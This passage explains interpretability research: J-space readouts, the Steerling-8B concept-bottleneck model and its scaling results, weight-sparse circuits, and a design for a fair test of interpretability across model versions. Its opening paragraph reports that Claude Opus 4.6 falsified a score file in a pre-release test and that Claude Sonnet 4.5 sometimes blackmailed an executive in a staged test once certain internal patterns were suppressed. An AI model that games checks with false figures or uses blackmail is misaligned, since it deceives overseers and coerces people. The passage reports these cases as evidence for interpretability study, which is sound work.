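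The words that appear in the J-space need interpretation. In a test before release, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file of scores instead of improving the system it was supposed to improve, and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it wrote the false figures. The word could reflect an intention to deceive, or it could just accurately describe what the model was doing. Changing the patterns gives better evidence. In a staged test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail an executive, the model never did, but it sometimes did when Anthropic suppressed patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional".

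### Models built to be understood

If training gives a model whatever properties it rewards, developers could reward understandable internals. The usual objection is that this would use up capacity the model needs. The model might also rely mainly on computation the reward doesn't cover. Of the tests of this idea described here, the largest is Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues trained on text labeled with more than 33,000 concepts.

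Its concept module sits just before the step that turns activations into token scores, and splits the activations into three parts:

activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own pattern, which the module multiplies by a strength between 0 and 1. The model learns the unnamed concepts without labels, and they outnumber the named ones by about three to one.

The researchers trained a series of small models, measured their interpretability in four ways, and used the results to predict Steerling's scores:

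| Measure | What it tests | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and data | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the module detects the labeled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Whether named and unnamed concepts carry different information | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (at most 1) | How much of a prediction comes from concepts, not the remainder | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
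| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | Whether the words a concept promotes match its name | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved as the computation given to the small models increased about a thousandfold. This was true of both ordinary models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models like Steerling, which learn to fill in hidden tokens.

The predictions from computation use the curve

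score = e ± A / Cᵝ

C is the amount of computation, e is the score the curve approaches with unlimited computation, and A and β determine how quickly it gets there. These curves explained 49% to 75% of the variation among the small models. Curves that used the number of weights and the amount of training text as separate variables explained 62% to 94%.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's independence loss, 1.55, was better than predicted. It was lower than the 2.16 predicted from computation, but two and a half times the 0.62 predicted by the curve based on size and data, which fitted the small diffusion models better. It therefore isn't clear whether Steerling separates its named and unnamed concepts better or worse than expected from the small models.

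The module's reduction in capability seems modest but is hard to pin down. Among ordinary models, loss fell in proportion to C^−0.070 with the module and C^−0.060 without it. Taken literally, this means that the penalty shrinks as models grow. However, the module accounts for about 89% of the weights in the smallest models, compared with about 4% in Steerling. Its size held back the smallest models, which the researchers acknowledge makes the improvement look steeper. Steerling's own loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 they predicted. Measuring the reduction directly would require training a second model of the same size on the same text without the module.

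Keeping the remainder involved a clear trade-off. Without it, every prediction would have to pass entirely through the concepts. The researchers tried removing it from a smaller model, but the model lost too much capability.

More training didn't always make Steerling easier to interpret either. Concept alignment peaked in the first third of pre-training. In the last third, named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information, which hadn't happened in trials on smaller models. Scores on two capability benchmarks also fell in the second half of the run. The researchers blamed their training schedules. A shorter second phase with revised methods and data cut the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55 and raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 17 points. Both capability and interpretability improved in that phase, but the researchers had changed the training to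 improve both.

### What the builders' measures leave out

Most of Steerling's measures test what its training directly rewarded, such as detecting the labeled concepts and leaving little in the remainder. Larger models usually get better at whatever their training rewards, so the improvement in these scores with scale isn't surprising. The exception is concept alignment, which training didn't directly reward, but a language model judged it, so the score depends partly on the judge.

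The concept contribution of 0.88 includes unnamed concepts, so the share from concepts that a person could look up by name could be much smaller. Suppose named concepts add 2 points to a token's score, unnamed concepts add 5 and the remainder adds 1. The concept contribution is then 7/8, or 0.875, but named concepts account for only a quarter of the score.

The concept loss is also hard to interpret. In a check on unseen text, the labeling system assigned each passage about eight of some 33,700 concepts. If the test passages had similar numbers of labels, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 1 in 4,100, would have a loss of around 0.0023. Steerling's loss of 0.002 is only slightly lower. The module may still have learned a lot, but we can't tell how much from this figure.

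Madsen and colleagues asked people to check the labels. Nine people saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, but not the concepts' names. In 55% of their responses, they judged that the words formed a recognizable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated how well labels fitted the words, and gave the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. The word lists came from the labeled text, so the study shows that the labels suit the text, but not that an outsider can use them to predict what Steerling will do.

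A stricter test is to strengthen a concept inside the model and see whether it appears in the output. After pre-training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how much the researchers strengthened them. Naming the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency than strengthening it. Extra training on this task helped, which means that Steerling had to learn to respond to its own concepts in this way, because the module didn't guarantee it.

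### Models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a different constraint, setting most of a model's weights to zero during training and leaving as few as 1 in 1,000 nonzero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it could still do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar pre-training loss. The one for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections.

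Steerling's module shows which concepts contributed to an answer but not how the earlier layers computed them, and its designers don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The sparse circuits explain how a model performs a task from beginning to end, but only for simple tasks in very small models. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability. The researchers found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

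Within these limits, enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to interpret. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made it easier to interpret but less capable.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people don't necessarily understand a circuit just because it is small, so they studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. In one, the model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a longer list would weaken the signal and cause errors, and it did. Longer lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar capability. The prediction could have failed, so its success is much better evidence of understanding than a score for circuit size. But the researchers had picked these three circuits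 because they looked simple.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also compared small models, including one with 70 million weights.

### Why release dates can't settle the question

If a developer scored six successive models and found that interpretability had risen along with capability, this would not show that greater capability caused the rise, because almost anything else that rose over the same period would also correlate strongly with capability. The interpretability scores could have risen because of better tools, stronger language models for explaining features and grading the explanations, or changes in training that the developer made for safety.

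Even if the models had become easier to interpret, greater capability might not be the reason. In Madsen and colleagues' results, concept loss and independence loss depended mainly on the number of weights, while concept alignment depended mainly on the amount of training text. A large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a lot could therefore be equally capable but differ in how easy they are to interpret.

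To find the cause, researchers themselves have to control how the models differ. They could train several models with the same method, changing only the size or the amount of training text, and examine them all with the same tool. Steerling's designers did this with small models, but their results apply only to models with a concept module and to the measures they chose. The same experiment on models without a concept module would be a better guide to ordinary upgrades.

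### A fair test

A developer could test whether its upgrades are becoming easier to understand by asking people to predict what each version will do:

1. The organizers draw a random sample of behaviors that both versions show, so that nobody can pick the ones with the simplest explanations.
2. Investigators get the same tool, computing budget and time for each version, and aren't told which version they have.
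3. They write down how the model's output will change if someone alters the input or a particular feature.
4. Graders who don't know the version compare the predictions with what the model actually does.
5. A control group makes the same predictions after using the model normally, without looking inside it.

The control group matters because a more capable model may be easier to predict even for people who can't see its internals. Suppose investigators who can see them predict the old version correctly 70% of the time and the new version 80%, while the control group scores 55% and 72%. Both groups predict the new version better, but the benefit of looking inside has fallen from 15 percentage points to 8.

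Equal computing budgets put larger models at a disadvantage, since describing them in the same detail takes more computation. That is appropriate for measuring how much computation it takes to understand a model. The organizers should also run the test with a budget that grows with the model, to find out whether a larger model's internals are messier. They could then repeat the test on both versions with a newer tool, to separate improvements in the tool from changes in the model.

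The main obstacle is the amount of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct predictions from 60% to 50%, the organizers might need nearly 400 behaviors for each version. If each behavior took a day to analyze, as the sparse circuits did, one person would need more than a year and a half per version. Judgements like those in the 2023 image study cost far less, roughly 12 cents each based on Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate of about $25,000 for more than 200,000, but each one shows only whether a person can guess what activates a single unit. A test of hundreds of behaviors would probably need an AI investigator like the one in AuditBench, and the organizers would have to use the same one for every version.
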